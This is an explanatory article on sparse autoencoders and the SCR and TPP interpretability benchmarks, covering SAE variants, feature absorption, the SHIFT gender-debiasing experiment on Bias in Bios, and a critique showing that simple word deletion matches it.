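# Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation: two tests of whether sparse autoencoders isolate concepts

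## Sparse autoencoders, probes and testing a concept by removing it

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) are two interpretability tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into many separate parts, in the hope that each part stands for one concept a person would recognise. In both tests, an evaluator removes the parts that appear to carry a concept and measures how the accuracy of some simple classifiers changes. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced both as automated tests based on SHIFT, a method in which a person picks the parts to delete.

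### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, the small open Google model used in much of the published work on SCR and TPP, this vector has 2,304 entries. Individual entries seldom correspond to a concept a person could name. A common explanation is that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and that a model fits in far more of these directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) starts from this explanation. SAEs are meant to recover these directions.

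It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and the ReLU function replaces every negative entry with zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one latent, or how strongly that latent fires on this token. Each latent also has a decoder direction $d_i$, which it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it fires.

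An SAE's width is its total number of latents. For *SAEBench*, the benchmark that made SCR and TPP standard, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with widths of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. Only a few latents fire on any one token, and the average number that do is the SAE's L0. In earlier work, the most interpretable latents came from SAEs with an L0 between about 20 and 200.

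In the basic design, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The squared error pulls the reconstruction towards the original. The other term adds up the activations and, with a weight $\lambda$, pushes most of them to zero. Ideally the penalty would be L0, the number of nonzero activations, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a count is flat almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The sum of the activations is used instead. The book also describes how an SAE could cut this penalty in half without changing $\hat{x}$, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Developers usually prevent this by fixing each $d_i$ at length one. Training uses no human labels.

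The penalty has a side effect: it punishes strong activations as well as numerous ones, so latents fire more weakly than they should. Several later designs avoid this by enforcing sparsity some other way. Five variants come up again and again in work on SCR and TPP:

- ReLU, also called "Standard", is the design above.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.
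- BatchTopK applies that limit to a whole batch of tokens at once, which, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out, leaves more latents for complex inputs and fewer for simple ones.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which training sets, and treats any activation below it as zero.
- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, must reconstruct $x$ several times over, for instance with the first 2,048 latents alone, then with the first 6,144, and so on up to the full width.

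The Matryoshka rule affects which latents reconstruct the input but doesn't set how many fire, so developers can combine it with another variant's sparsity rule, usually BatchTopK.

### Why reconstruction and sparsity are not enough

Researchers cannot directly check whether an SAE has found the concepts inside a language model, because nobody has a list of those concepts (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*). They have to rely on proxies instead. The oldest proxy is the training objective itself, which is how closely $\hat{x}$ matches $x$ at a given L0.

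The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, the standard measure of an SAE, can favour one that contains no concepts. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE of unlimited width with an L0 of one. It could assign a separate latent to every activation vector it meets and reconstruct each vector perfectly with that latent alone. No SAE could score better on the standard measure, but this one would be a lookup table. Real SAEs are far from this extreme, but training still rewards any arrangement that activates fewer latents, whether or not the latents match concepts. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a good trade-off as necessary but not sufficient, and Barez and colleagues warn that improving it does not reliably improve results on practical tasks. A more informative test needs concepts that people have already labelled.

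### Reading a concept and removing it

The usual tool for this is the probe, a linear classifier that takes a model's activations as input. For a concept such as "this biography describes a nurse", it computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are learned from labelled examples and the function $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. Each label applies to a whole text, but a model produces one vector per token, so researchers often average over tokens. SAEBench's sparse-probing test, which uses latents instead of raw activations, cuts each text to 128 tokens, averages each latent over all tokens except padding, and trains the classifier on the averages. Taking the maximum instead gave slightly lower accuracy.

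An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept and that a linear boundary in activation space can separate the cases. It does not show that the language model uses this information. SCR and TPP have the same limitation because both measure how a deletion affects a probe, not how it affects the model's output.

A latent can relate to a concept in two quite different ways. One can read the concept from it, if it fires when the concept is present and stays silent otherwise. Or one can remove the concept by deleting it. The standard deletion is zero-ablation, which sets the activations of a chosen set $S$ of latents to zero and leaves everything else as it was:

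$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i, \qquad w \cdot x' = w \cdot x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

The left-hand formula assumes that the evaluator adds back whatever part of $x$ the SAE failed to reconstruct, as Karvonen and colleagues typically do for SCR and TPP. This prevents a large reconstruction error from obscuring the effect of the deletion. However, if part of a concept is in the unreconstructed part of $x$, it will remain there whichever latents are deleted.

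The right-hand formula shows why deleting a latent may not remove the concept it detects. Deletion affects the probe's output only through the product $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely the latent's decoder direction aligns with the probe's weights. A latent could perfectly detect female pronouns and still have a decoder direction at right angles to the gender probe's weights, so deleting it would not change the probe's output. Chanin created this situation artificially by shuffling an SAE's decoder directions among its latents. Scores on tests of reading barely changed, while SCR and TPP scores collapsed.

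Both tests set latents to zero rather than pushing them up or down (known as steering), because steering would be too easy a test. Pushing hard on a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if dozens of others carry the same concept. Zeroing completely removes the concept's influence only if the evaluator has found all the latents that carry it.

### Completeness and isolation

Karvonen and colleagues use removal to test for two properties. Completeness means a small set of latents carries all of a concept. Isolation means the set carries only that concept, so different concepts belong to different latents.

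A small invented example separates them. Suppose that a model marks "female" along a direction $g$ and "nurse" along a direction $p$ at right angles to it, each of length one, and that a biography of a female nurse produces $x = g + p$. A gender probe reads off the amount of $g$ and a profession probe the amount of $p$. Three SAEs could all reconstruct $x$ perfectly and behave quite differently under deletion:

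| What the latents add to the reconstruction | Latent zeroed | Gender left | Profession left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "female" adds $g$; "nurse" adds $p$ | "female" | 0 | 1 |
| "female name" adds ½$g$; "female pronoun" adds ½$g$; "nurse" adds $p$ | "female name" | ½ | 1 |
| "female nurse" adds $g + p$ | "female nurse" | 0 | 0 |

With a single latent for "female", removal is complete and isolated, because deleting the latent removes all the gender signal and nothing else. When names and pronouns have separate latents, deleting one of them is still isolated but leaves half the gender signal. Deleting the "female nurse" latent removes all the gender signal, but it also removes the profession. This last solution is the sparsest of the three, with one latent firing instead of two or three. Bussmann and colleagues call this merging of concepts feature composition, and give the example of an SAE that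 has a latent for "red triangle" but none for "red" or "triangle".

### Splitting and absorption

Two other distortions matter for removal, and researchers have documented both in real SAEs. Chanin and colleagues studied them mainly in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. They used the first letter of a token as their test concept because the right answer is undisputed.

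Feature splitting is the spread of one concept over several latents. "A is for Absorption" reports two latents for the letter L in one Gemma Scope SAE, one firing on capitals and the other on lowercase. The paper does not consider this necessarily a problem, since each latent is easy to identify and someone might prefer the finer distinction. But SCR and TPP delete a fixed number of latents, the ablation budget, so a concept split over more latents than the budget allows will partly remain. An SAE can therefore score poorly because it splits concepts finely, even if it does not confuse one concept with another.

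Feature absorption is a less excusable problem, in which a general latent does not fire wherever a more specific one does. In another Gemma Scope SAE, a latent that seemed to detect "starts with S" fired on most such tokens but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the letter direction. Deleting it affected the model's spelling of the word much more than deleting any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the letter direction from the "short" latent and then deleted what remained. The information about the letter was therefore in the "short" latent, where nobody would have looked for it.

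The sparsity penalty is enough to cause this. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for "short", at right angles and of length one. When both concepts are present, an SAE that fires a separate latent for each has a penalty of 2. An SAE with one latent along $s + t$, rescaled to length one, needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to produce the same vector, so its penalty is about 1.41. Whenever one concept implies another, the distorted solution has the lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this and demonstrate it in a toy experiment with four artificial features. An SAE with four latents recovered the features perfectly when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one feature fired only if another did. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested on a real language model, and more of it in wider and sparser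 ones.

Absorption also affects gender latents. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on a small model of children's stories. At 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". At 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily" and "Sue", which each had their own latent. To reduce absorption, they propose Matryoshka SAEs, in which the early latents have to reconstruct the activations without the more specific ones. On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70% against 72%, so anyone who judged by reconstruction alone would have picked BatchTopK.

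Absorption can make a concept hard to remove cleanly. The word "actress", for example, implies "female". If a latent for "actress" has absorbed the gender direction, deleting the general "female" latent leaves the gender signal from this word in place. Deleting the "actress" latent as well would remove that signal, but also the information about profession. The evaluator therefore has to accept either incomplete removal or the loss of another concept. How much this matters in practice depends on how much of a biography's gender signal comes from such words rather than from pronouns, which can't be determined from the spelling experiments.

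### Earlier methods of concept erasure

Removing a concept from a model's representations is an older project than the SAE, and it began with a concern about bias. Karvonen and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, trace it to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2016 used principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation in data, to locate a gender direction in word representations. Once one has a direction $v$ of length one, erasing it is a projection:

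$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new classifier can often still detect the concept in what is left. Iterative nullspace projection (Ravfogel et al., 2020) therefore trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the direction it relies on, and repeats both steps on the result until new classifiers fail. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues replaced this loop with a closed-form method, LEACE, which removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect the concept.

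All of these methods use labels to construct a direction for the concept. An SAE learns its directions without labels, and SCR and TPP use labels only to choose among its latents. This restriction is a handicap for removing a concept, and Karvonen and colleagues say they were not trying to improve on the best erasure methods. But it is the reason to use the tests to evaluate an SAE. LEACE can erase gender from activations regardless of what an SAE has learned, whereas deleting a few latents erases it cleanly only if the SAE has learned something close to the concept.

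### SAEBench and its two datasets

SAEBench is a suite of eight evaluations, including SCR and TPP. The other six measure reconstruction, sparse probing, absorption, how well another language model can describe what a latent responds to, how well deletion-like edits make a model forget dangerous biology, and how cleanly one can change a single fact about an entity, such as the country a city belongs to. Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, which they trained on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. After the preparatory work, SCR takes about six minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card, and TPP takes about two. In May 2026, Chanin called SAEBench the de facto standard in a paper that advises against using SCR and TPP. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still used both tests that November.

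SCR and TPP use the same two datasets. Bias in Bios (De-Arteaga et al., 2019) contains professional biographies labeled by occupation and gender. Amazon Reviews (Hou et al., 2024) contains product reviews labeled by product category and rating, with the rating serving as a sentiment label. SCR needs two labels per text and uses four pairs of classes from each dataset, including professor and nurse, surgeon and psychologist, and books and CDs. It treats gender as the spurious attribute in the biographies and sentiment as the spurious attribute in the reviews. TPP needs one label per text and uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five product categories.

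The labels cover only gender, sentiment and a couple of dozen professions and product types, while a wide SAE has 65,000 latents, most of which have nothing to do with any of these. The language model must also represent the concepts well enough for a probe to find them. In the 2024 experiments, probes on the very small model Pythia-70M identified product categories so poorly that Karvonen and colleagues left the Amazon data out for that model.

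## The original demonstration: taking gender out of a profession classifier

SCR and TPP grew out of an experiment on the biographies of professors and nurses. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a profession classifier that relied heavily on gender, then repaired it by zeroing the SAE latents that a person judged irrelevant to profession. They called the method Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). The first version of the paper covered only Pythia-70M, and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) added Gemma-2-2B.

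### A training set with two right answers

The researchers trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios. They call this the ambiguous set, because gender predicts the label exactly as well as profession does. They tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. A classifier that relies on gender does badly on this set.

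Most methods for removing a spurious cue need some labelled examples in which the cue and the target disagree, such as a few male nurses. Marks and colleagues wanted a method for cases where nobody has such examples. They mention datasets in which each class comes from a different source, and language models that learn from human feedback, where "the behaviour is desirable" and "the overseer approves of it" may predict the reward equally well. *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (Marks, 2024) separates a relaxed version of this problem, in which one has texts where the two signals differ but no labels for them, from a hard version, in which one doesn't even have the texts. SHIFT is meant to solve the hard version.

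### The four steps

The classifier is a linear probe on the model's activations, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. For Pythia-70M it reads layer 4, the second to last. SHIFT then edits the model underneath the probe:

1. Rank the latents. The researchers estimate how much the probe's error would change if each latent were zero, and keep those whose effect passes a threshold. They do this for SAEs throughout the model, not only at the probe's layer.
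2. Judge them. A person inspects each remaining latent and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Zero the irrelevant ones.
4. Retrain the probe, if desired, on the same ambiguous set, using activations from the edited model.

The first step needs an approximation. Pythia has 16 SAEs at or below the probe's layer, three for each of five layers and one for the embeddings, and each has about 33,000 latents. Measuring every effect exactly would take a separate run of the model for every latent. Let $m$ be the probe's loss, the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct label. For a latent with activation $a$, the exact effect of deletion is $m$ with the latent at zero minus $m$ with the latent at $a$. The cheapest estimate multiplies the gradient of $m$ by $-a$, which is accurate if the loss changes along a straight line. This estimate came out too low in the earliest layers,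 so Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient at ten points between zero and $a$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = -a \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\frac{k}{10}a}$$

They summed these estimates over the tokens of each biography, then averaged the sums across biographies. That left 67 latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

They judged the latents using Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and the output words it promotes. One latent fired on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née", so they ablated it. They kept another that fired on "RN" and "nurse". Many of the Pythia latents detected gendered pronouns or names. They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia latents and 43 of the 46 Gemma latents irrelevant to profession.

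This procedure uses information from outside the ambiguous set, though no labels. A comment under *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* suggests that the general text used to train the SAEs may supply the missing examples. That text presumably includes male nurses and female professors, and a person who reads a latent's top passages sees what it responds to outside the ambiguous set. The person also knows that the classifier should ignore gender, which nobody could learn from any amount of ambiguous data. Marks and colleagues acknowledge the extra unlabelled text. They also built the bias into the data themselves, so the experiment did not test whether someone could discover a bias they didn't already know about.

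### Results

All figures below are percentages on the balanced set. The gender columns show how often the profession classifier's predictions match the gender labels, treating "nurse" as "woman", so a classifier that ignores gender gets 50. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
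|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased probe | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents zeroed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
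| Latent skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle probe | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The profession and gender columns contain more than they seem to. Because the four groups are equal in size, profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$ together determine how the classifier does on people who fit the training pattern and on people who break it:

$$\text{fit the pattern} = P + G - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{break the pattern} = \tfrac{1}{2} + P - G$$

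The biased Pythia probe was 99.3% accurate on male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% accurate on male nurses and female professors, for whom gender and profession pointed to different labels. Its overall accuracy of 61.9% doesn't show how often it failed on the second group.

SHIFT raised the accuracy of the Pythia-based profession classifier to 88.5% without retraining. Zeroing the same number of random latents had no effect, but this is a weak control because most latents in a wide SAE are inactive on any given text. In the Pythia attention SAEs, at most a fifth of the latents activated at all in a sample of 512 tokens.

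SHIFT worked less cleanly on Gemma. It lowered the gender figure to 51.5%, but profession accuracy reached only 76.0%, and accuracy in the worst group was no better than chance. By the formula above, accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from nearly 100% to about 77.5%, so the deletion hurt the classifier even where gender and profession agreed. Retraining then raised profession accuracy to 95.0%, matching the oracle. The deletion must therefore have left the information about profession in the activations but made the old probe fit them poorly. The automated score built on SHIFT omits the retraining step, so it doesn't show whether a deletion removed information or only made the old probe fit poorly.

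Retraining is also the stricter test of whether the gender signal is gone, because the probe is retrained only on male professors and female nurses and so could learn to use gender again. Its gender accuracy stayed at about 52% for both models. This doesn't prove that the deletion removed all gender information, since a weak gender signal adds little for a probe that already has a strong profession signal. Measuring what was left would require training a new probe to predict gender from the edited activations.

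### The competing methods

Concept bottleneck probing is the only other method in the table that works under the same restriction on labels as SHIFT. The researchers chose 20 keywords related to the two professions, including "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and computed a vector for each from the language model's activations. They described each biography by its similarity to the 20 vectors and trained a probe on those 20 numbers. This method requires a person to list the concepts the classifier should use, whereas SHIFT has a person remove the unwanted ones. Since concept bottleneck probing includes training on the restricted input, the fair comparison is SHIFT with retraining, which beat it by about ten points on Pythia and five on Gemma. Concept bottleneck probing did much better than SHIFT without retraining on Gemma, and it needed no SAEs.

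The two skylines use labels that SHIFT isn't given. For each, Marks and colleagues ranked units (the model's own neurons in one, SAE latents in the other) by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, then ablated as many as SHIFT had. The neuron version did worse than SHIFT on Pythia and made the biased Gemma probe slightly worse. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in gender are also useful for profession, which is a failure of isolation in the sense used earlier. They had planned to run SHIFT on neurons too, but gave up because they couldn't interpret the neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave the Pythia neurons most involved in the task an average interpretability of 36.0, and the corresponding latents 81.5.

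This comparison with neurons is the best evidence in the experiment that SAEs help. The latent skyline, which picks the latents with the largest effect on gender, matched SHIFT's accuracy on Pythia and had lower worst-group accuracy. This suggests that little accuracy was lost by relying on human judgement to choose latents. "Skyline" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since removing the latents with the largest effect on gender does not guarantee the best profession classifier.

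How much bias there was to remove also depended on choices made in advance. For Pythia, the researchers chose the probe's layer by its accuracy on ambiguous data. For Gemma, many layers did equally well by that measure, so they used the balanced set to choose layer 22, where the biased probe generalised worst, leaving the most room for improvement. In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues trained Gemma probes on the same two professions and found the opposite pattern, with the probes predicting profession (86% accuracy) better than gender (64%). With a large training batch, their Gemma probes barely picked up gender. The bias that SHIFT removed from Gemma was real, but its size can't be assumed to be typical of that model.

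### Ten latents at the embedding layer

SHIFT's 55 Pythia latents came from 16 SAEs, and it is natural to ask which of them mattered. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with deletions at different sites:

| Where latents were zeroed in Pythia-70M | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59 |
| Standard SAEs, embedding and layers 0–4 | 88 |
| Standard SAE, embedding only | 86 |
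| Standard SAEs, layers 0–4 | 84 |
| Standard SAEs, layers 3–4 | 81 |
| Standard SAEs, layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79 |
| One TopK SAE, layer 4, residual stream | 90 |

The residual stream is a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. It starts as the embedding, where a token's vector depends only on which token it is, so "she" has the same vector in every biography. A latent at the embedding can therefore detect particular words but not their context. Deleting only these latents gave 86%, nearly as much as using all 16 SAEs.

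*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (Tim Hua, 2025) replicated this result and added worst-group accuracy. Of the original 55 latents, 10 belonged to the embedding SAE. Deleting only these 10 gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76% for deleting all 55. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% in the worst group. The two smaller deletions gave similar overall accuracy, but deleting the 10 word detectors did considerably more for the people the biased probe misjudged most.

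The other 45 latents also helped, since 84% is still far above the biased probe's accuracy. Both sets probably capture much of the same signal, the embedding latents at its source and the later ones on its way to the probe. Embedding latents cannot explain the Gemma result, because Marks and colleagues used no embedding SAE for that model; the available ones were small and experimental. But latents in Gemma's early layers may still be little more than word detectors, and Hua ran no separate experiment on Gemma.

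In the last row of the table, one TopK SAE at the probe's own layer reached 90%, compared with 88% for 16 Standard SAEs spread over the model. With only one pair of professions and no error margins, that gap is too small to show that the TopK SAE was better. Standard SAEs on the residual stream of layers 3 and 4 reached only 79%, which suggests that the design of the SAE made a difference, but the table doesn't include the most direct comparison, a Standard SAE at layer 4 alone. Because one SAE worked this well, an evaluator could score SAEs one at a time, without a full set for the whole model, and both SCR and TPP depend on this.

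Latents in a late-layer SAE can also fire on more than individual words, because by layer 4 each token's vector contains information from earlier tokens. But the vector still contains plenty of information about the token itself. A latent that fires on "she" at layer 4 would work as well in this experiment as one that fires on "she" at the embedding, so the 90% result doesn't show that the TopK latents represent gender any more abstractly.

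### Deleting the words instead

If the useful latents are word detectors, deleting the words might be enough. Hua removed pronouns, possessives and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then trained an ordinary probe on the ambiguous set. At layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy. This matched SHIFT with retraining, which had used 16 SAEs and a human judge to reach 93.1% and 89.0%.

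The match depends on the layer. With the probe at layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had put theirs, word deletion gave only 86.5%, well below SHIFT with retraining. Someone who has only the ambiguous set can't see directly that layer 1 generalises better, so the 93.7% somewhat overstates how well the simple method would do in practice. Hua also showed that the task hardly needs a language model. A probe trained on a different model's embeddings of the ambiguous set, with the words removed, reached 92.7%. The oracle probe on the same embeddings got 89%, though this was with a single random seed. Averaging embeddings over a text discards word order, so this classifier had little more than a bag of words as input.

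De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) had already tested word deletion when they introduced this dataset in *Bias in Bios*. They deleted first names as well as pronouns and titles, and trained classifiers to recognise 28 occupations. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. Deletion narrowed the gap between how often the classifiers recognised men and women in the same occupation, but the gap remained very large for some occupations. After deletion, on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a classifier could still correctly predict gender 65.5% of the time from a bag of words, and 68.2% of the time with a recurrent neural network that read the words in order. The network relied on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female".

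Word deletion is imperfect in general, but it works well enough for professors and nurses because of how the dataset labels gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues had no direct record of anyone's gender, so they inferred it from the pronouns in each biography. The cue that SHIFT removes is therefore, almost by construction, a handful of common words.

### Marks's reply

Samuel Marks, the first author of the SHIFT paper, replied to Hua in the comments and accepted the main criticism. He distinguished whether the method works as intended from whether it beats simpler ones. The method could have failed to work as intended if, for instance, the deletions had left enough of the gender signal for a retrained probe to learn it again, but the experiment ruled that out. He agreed that word deletion refutes the claim that the method beats simpler ones.

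SHIFT would have an advantage over word deletion if it worked for concepts with no fixed vocabulary, where word deletion fails, but Marks is not convinced that it would. SHIFT may have succeeded on the biographies only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. He regards the results without embedding latents, on both models, as very weak evidence that SHIFT works more generally, and he thinks only further experiments can settle the question.

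He also mentions what he calls a more minor advantage. Someone who inspects the latents behind a classifier's decisions might notice a spurious cue that nobody had thought of, whereas deleting words requires knowing the cue in advance. The experiment did not test this, since the researchers already knew about the gender cue. In a separate comment, Marks himself is unsure whether interpretability is useful for discovering such correlations. He was impressed that the demonstration could remove a known correlation without labelled data that isolates it. The success of word deletion makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder tasks, but he still thinks the approach makes sense in principle.

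That position seems about right, but it means the case for SAEs depends mostly on the argument rather than the experiment. SAEs add little if a person already knows the unwanted concept and can list the words for it. They might add a great deal for a concept with no such list, but the biographies offer no way to test this.

### What a word-level cue can show

Two different SAEs could produce the same results on this dataset. One has a latent for the concept "female", which fires on pronouns and names but also on a passage that implies the subject's gender without any of these words. The other has separate latents for "she", "her" and "Mrs", but none for the general concept. Zeroing the right latents would repair the profession probe in both cases. The experiment can show that an SAE separates the words that mark gender from the words that mark profession, which neurons did not do, but it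 can't show which of these two kinds of SAE was tested.

The 2019 figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the biographies contain little gender information beyond individual words. After the obvious gender words were removed, a small recurrent network that read the biographies in order predicted gender less than three points better than a bag of words did. A modern language model would probably extract more. The probe adds to the problem by averaging over tokens, so a feature of one common word contributes to the result wherever the word appears, regardless of context.

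A better test would need a cue that word deletion can't remove. Marks suggests comparing SHIFT and word deletion on the Amazon reviews, where the unwanted attribute is sentiment. Hua would rather see SHIFT applied to probes for deception, or to reward models that fail to distinguish correct answers from flattering ones, because safety researchers need to separate those concepts. Both cases would be much harder, since nobody could list the words that make an answer sycophantic.

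Researchers still use the biographies to compare methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which matches or slightly exceeds SHIFT's profession accuracy and keeps gender accuracy near 50%. The comparison includes SHIFT, concept bottleneck probing and an oracle, but not word deletion. A method that found only the latents for "he" and "she" might do just as well.

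## How spurious correlation removal is scored

SCR keeps the biased profession probe from the SHIFT experiment but uses a formula, instead of a person, to choose which latents to delete. It uses a single SAE, at the layer the probe reads, and never retrains the probe after deleting latents. The 2024 version could also use a language model to choose the latents, but SAEBench uses only the formula.

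### The procedure

For a pair of classes such as professor and nurse, Karvonen and colleagues run the SAEBench version like this:

1. Divide the texts into a biased set, with only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced set, with all four combinations.
2. Train the biased probe on the biased set.
3. Train a second probe to predict gender, and an oracle probe to predict profession.
4. Give every latent an attribution score for how much it helps the gender probe tell men from women.
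5. Zero the N latents with the largest absolute scores.
6. Run the biased probe, unchanged, on the edited activations of the balanced set, and measure how often it predicts profession correctly.

If the N latents carry all of the gender signal and nothing else, deleting them leaves the biased probe with only the profession signal, and it becomes almost as accurate as the oracle. If they carry only part of the gender signal, accuracy rises less. If they also carry profession, deleting them removes some of that signal too, and accuracy may even fall. A middling score can therefore result from incomplete removal, poor isolation or both.

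The gender probe requires gender labels, which SHIFT did not use, so SCR is closer to the latent skyline from the SHIFT experiment than to SHIFT itself, as Karvonen and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper. Using these labels is reasonable for evaluating SAEs, because a bad choice of latents would otherwise count against the SAE. It would be a serious flaw in a method for repairing classifiers, since anyone with both sets of labels could train an unbiased probe.

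### The attribution score

Let $u$ be the weights of the gender probe, with positive outputs meaning "female". The attribution score of latent $i$ is

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot u)\,(\bar z_i^{\,\text{women}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{men}})$$

The first factor is how far one unit of the latent's activation moves the probe's output. The second is how much more strongly the latent fires, on average, in biographies of women than in those of men. Suppose a latent for "she" moves the output by 0.5 per unit and has an average activation of 4 for women and 0.2 for men. Its score is 0.5 × (4 − 0.2) = 1.9. A latent that fires on commas and has the same average activation for both groups scores zero, however strongly it moves the probe. A latent whose decoder direction is at right angles to $u$ also scores zero.

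The score has a simple interpretation that follows from the probe being linear. Let $y$ be the probe's output before it becomes a probability, and let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Then

$$\bar y^{\,\text{women}} - \bar y^{\,\text{men}} = \sum_i I_i + u\cdot(\bar e^{\,\text{women}} - \bar e^{\,\text{men}})$$

Each latent's attribution score is its contribution to the gap between the probe's average outputs for women and men. The scores of all the latents add up to that gap, except for the part due to what the SAE doesn't reconstruct. These scores are exact, whereas SHIFT had to estimate the effects of latents in layers below its probe. Karvonen and colleagues note that using an SAE at a different layer from the probe would again require approximation, as well as extra runs of the language model.

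Published descriptions of the ranking differ. The 2024 paper's general account of latent selection takes the latents with the highest scores, but its section on SCR takes those with the highest absolute scores, as does SAEBench. Chanin describes them only as the latents most associated with the spurious attribute. The evaluator doesn't need absolute values to catch latents for both genders, because a latent for "he" has a positive score, just like one for "she". It fires more on men, which makes the second factor negative, and pushes the probe towards "male", which makes the first factor negative too.

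A latent with a negative score fires more on women but pushes the probe towards "male", or the reverse, perhaps because it corrects for another latent that overshoots. Removing it would widen the gap between the probe's average outputs for women and men. Ranking by absolute value can therefore use part of the ablation budget on latents whose removal strengthens the gender signal. How much this matters depends on how many large negative scores an SAE produces.

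### The language-model judge

The 2024 paper describes two ways to choose latents. The first, which stays close to SHIFT, ranks latents by their absolute attribution to the biased probe, without using gender labels, and then has a language model discard those related to profession. The second, which SAEBench uses, ranks latents by their attribution to the gender probe and needs no language model.

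The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. For each latent, it received the five passages from 10,000 samples of web text that activated the latent most strongly, and the five output tokens the latent promoted most. After four worked examples, it rated how strongly the latent related to each concept on a scale from 0 to 4. It tended to miss real relations, so Karvonen and colleagues counted any rating of 1 or higher as a relation.

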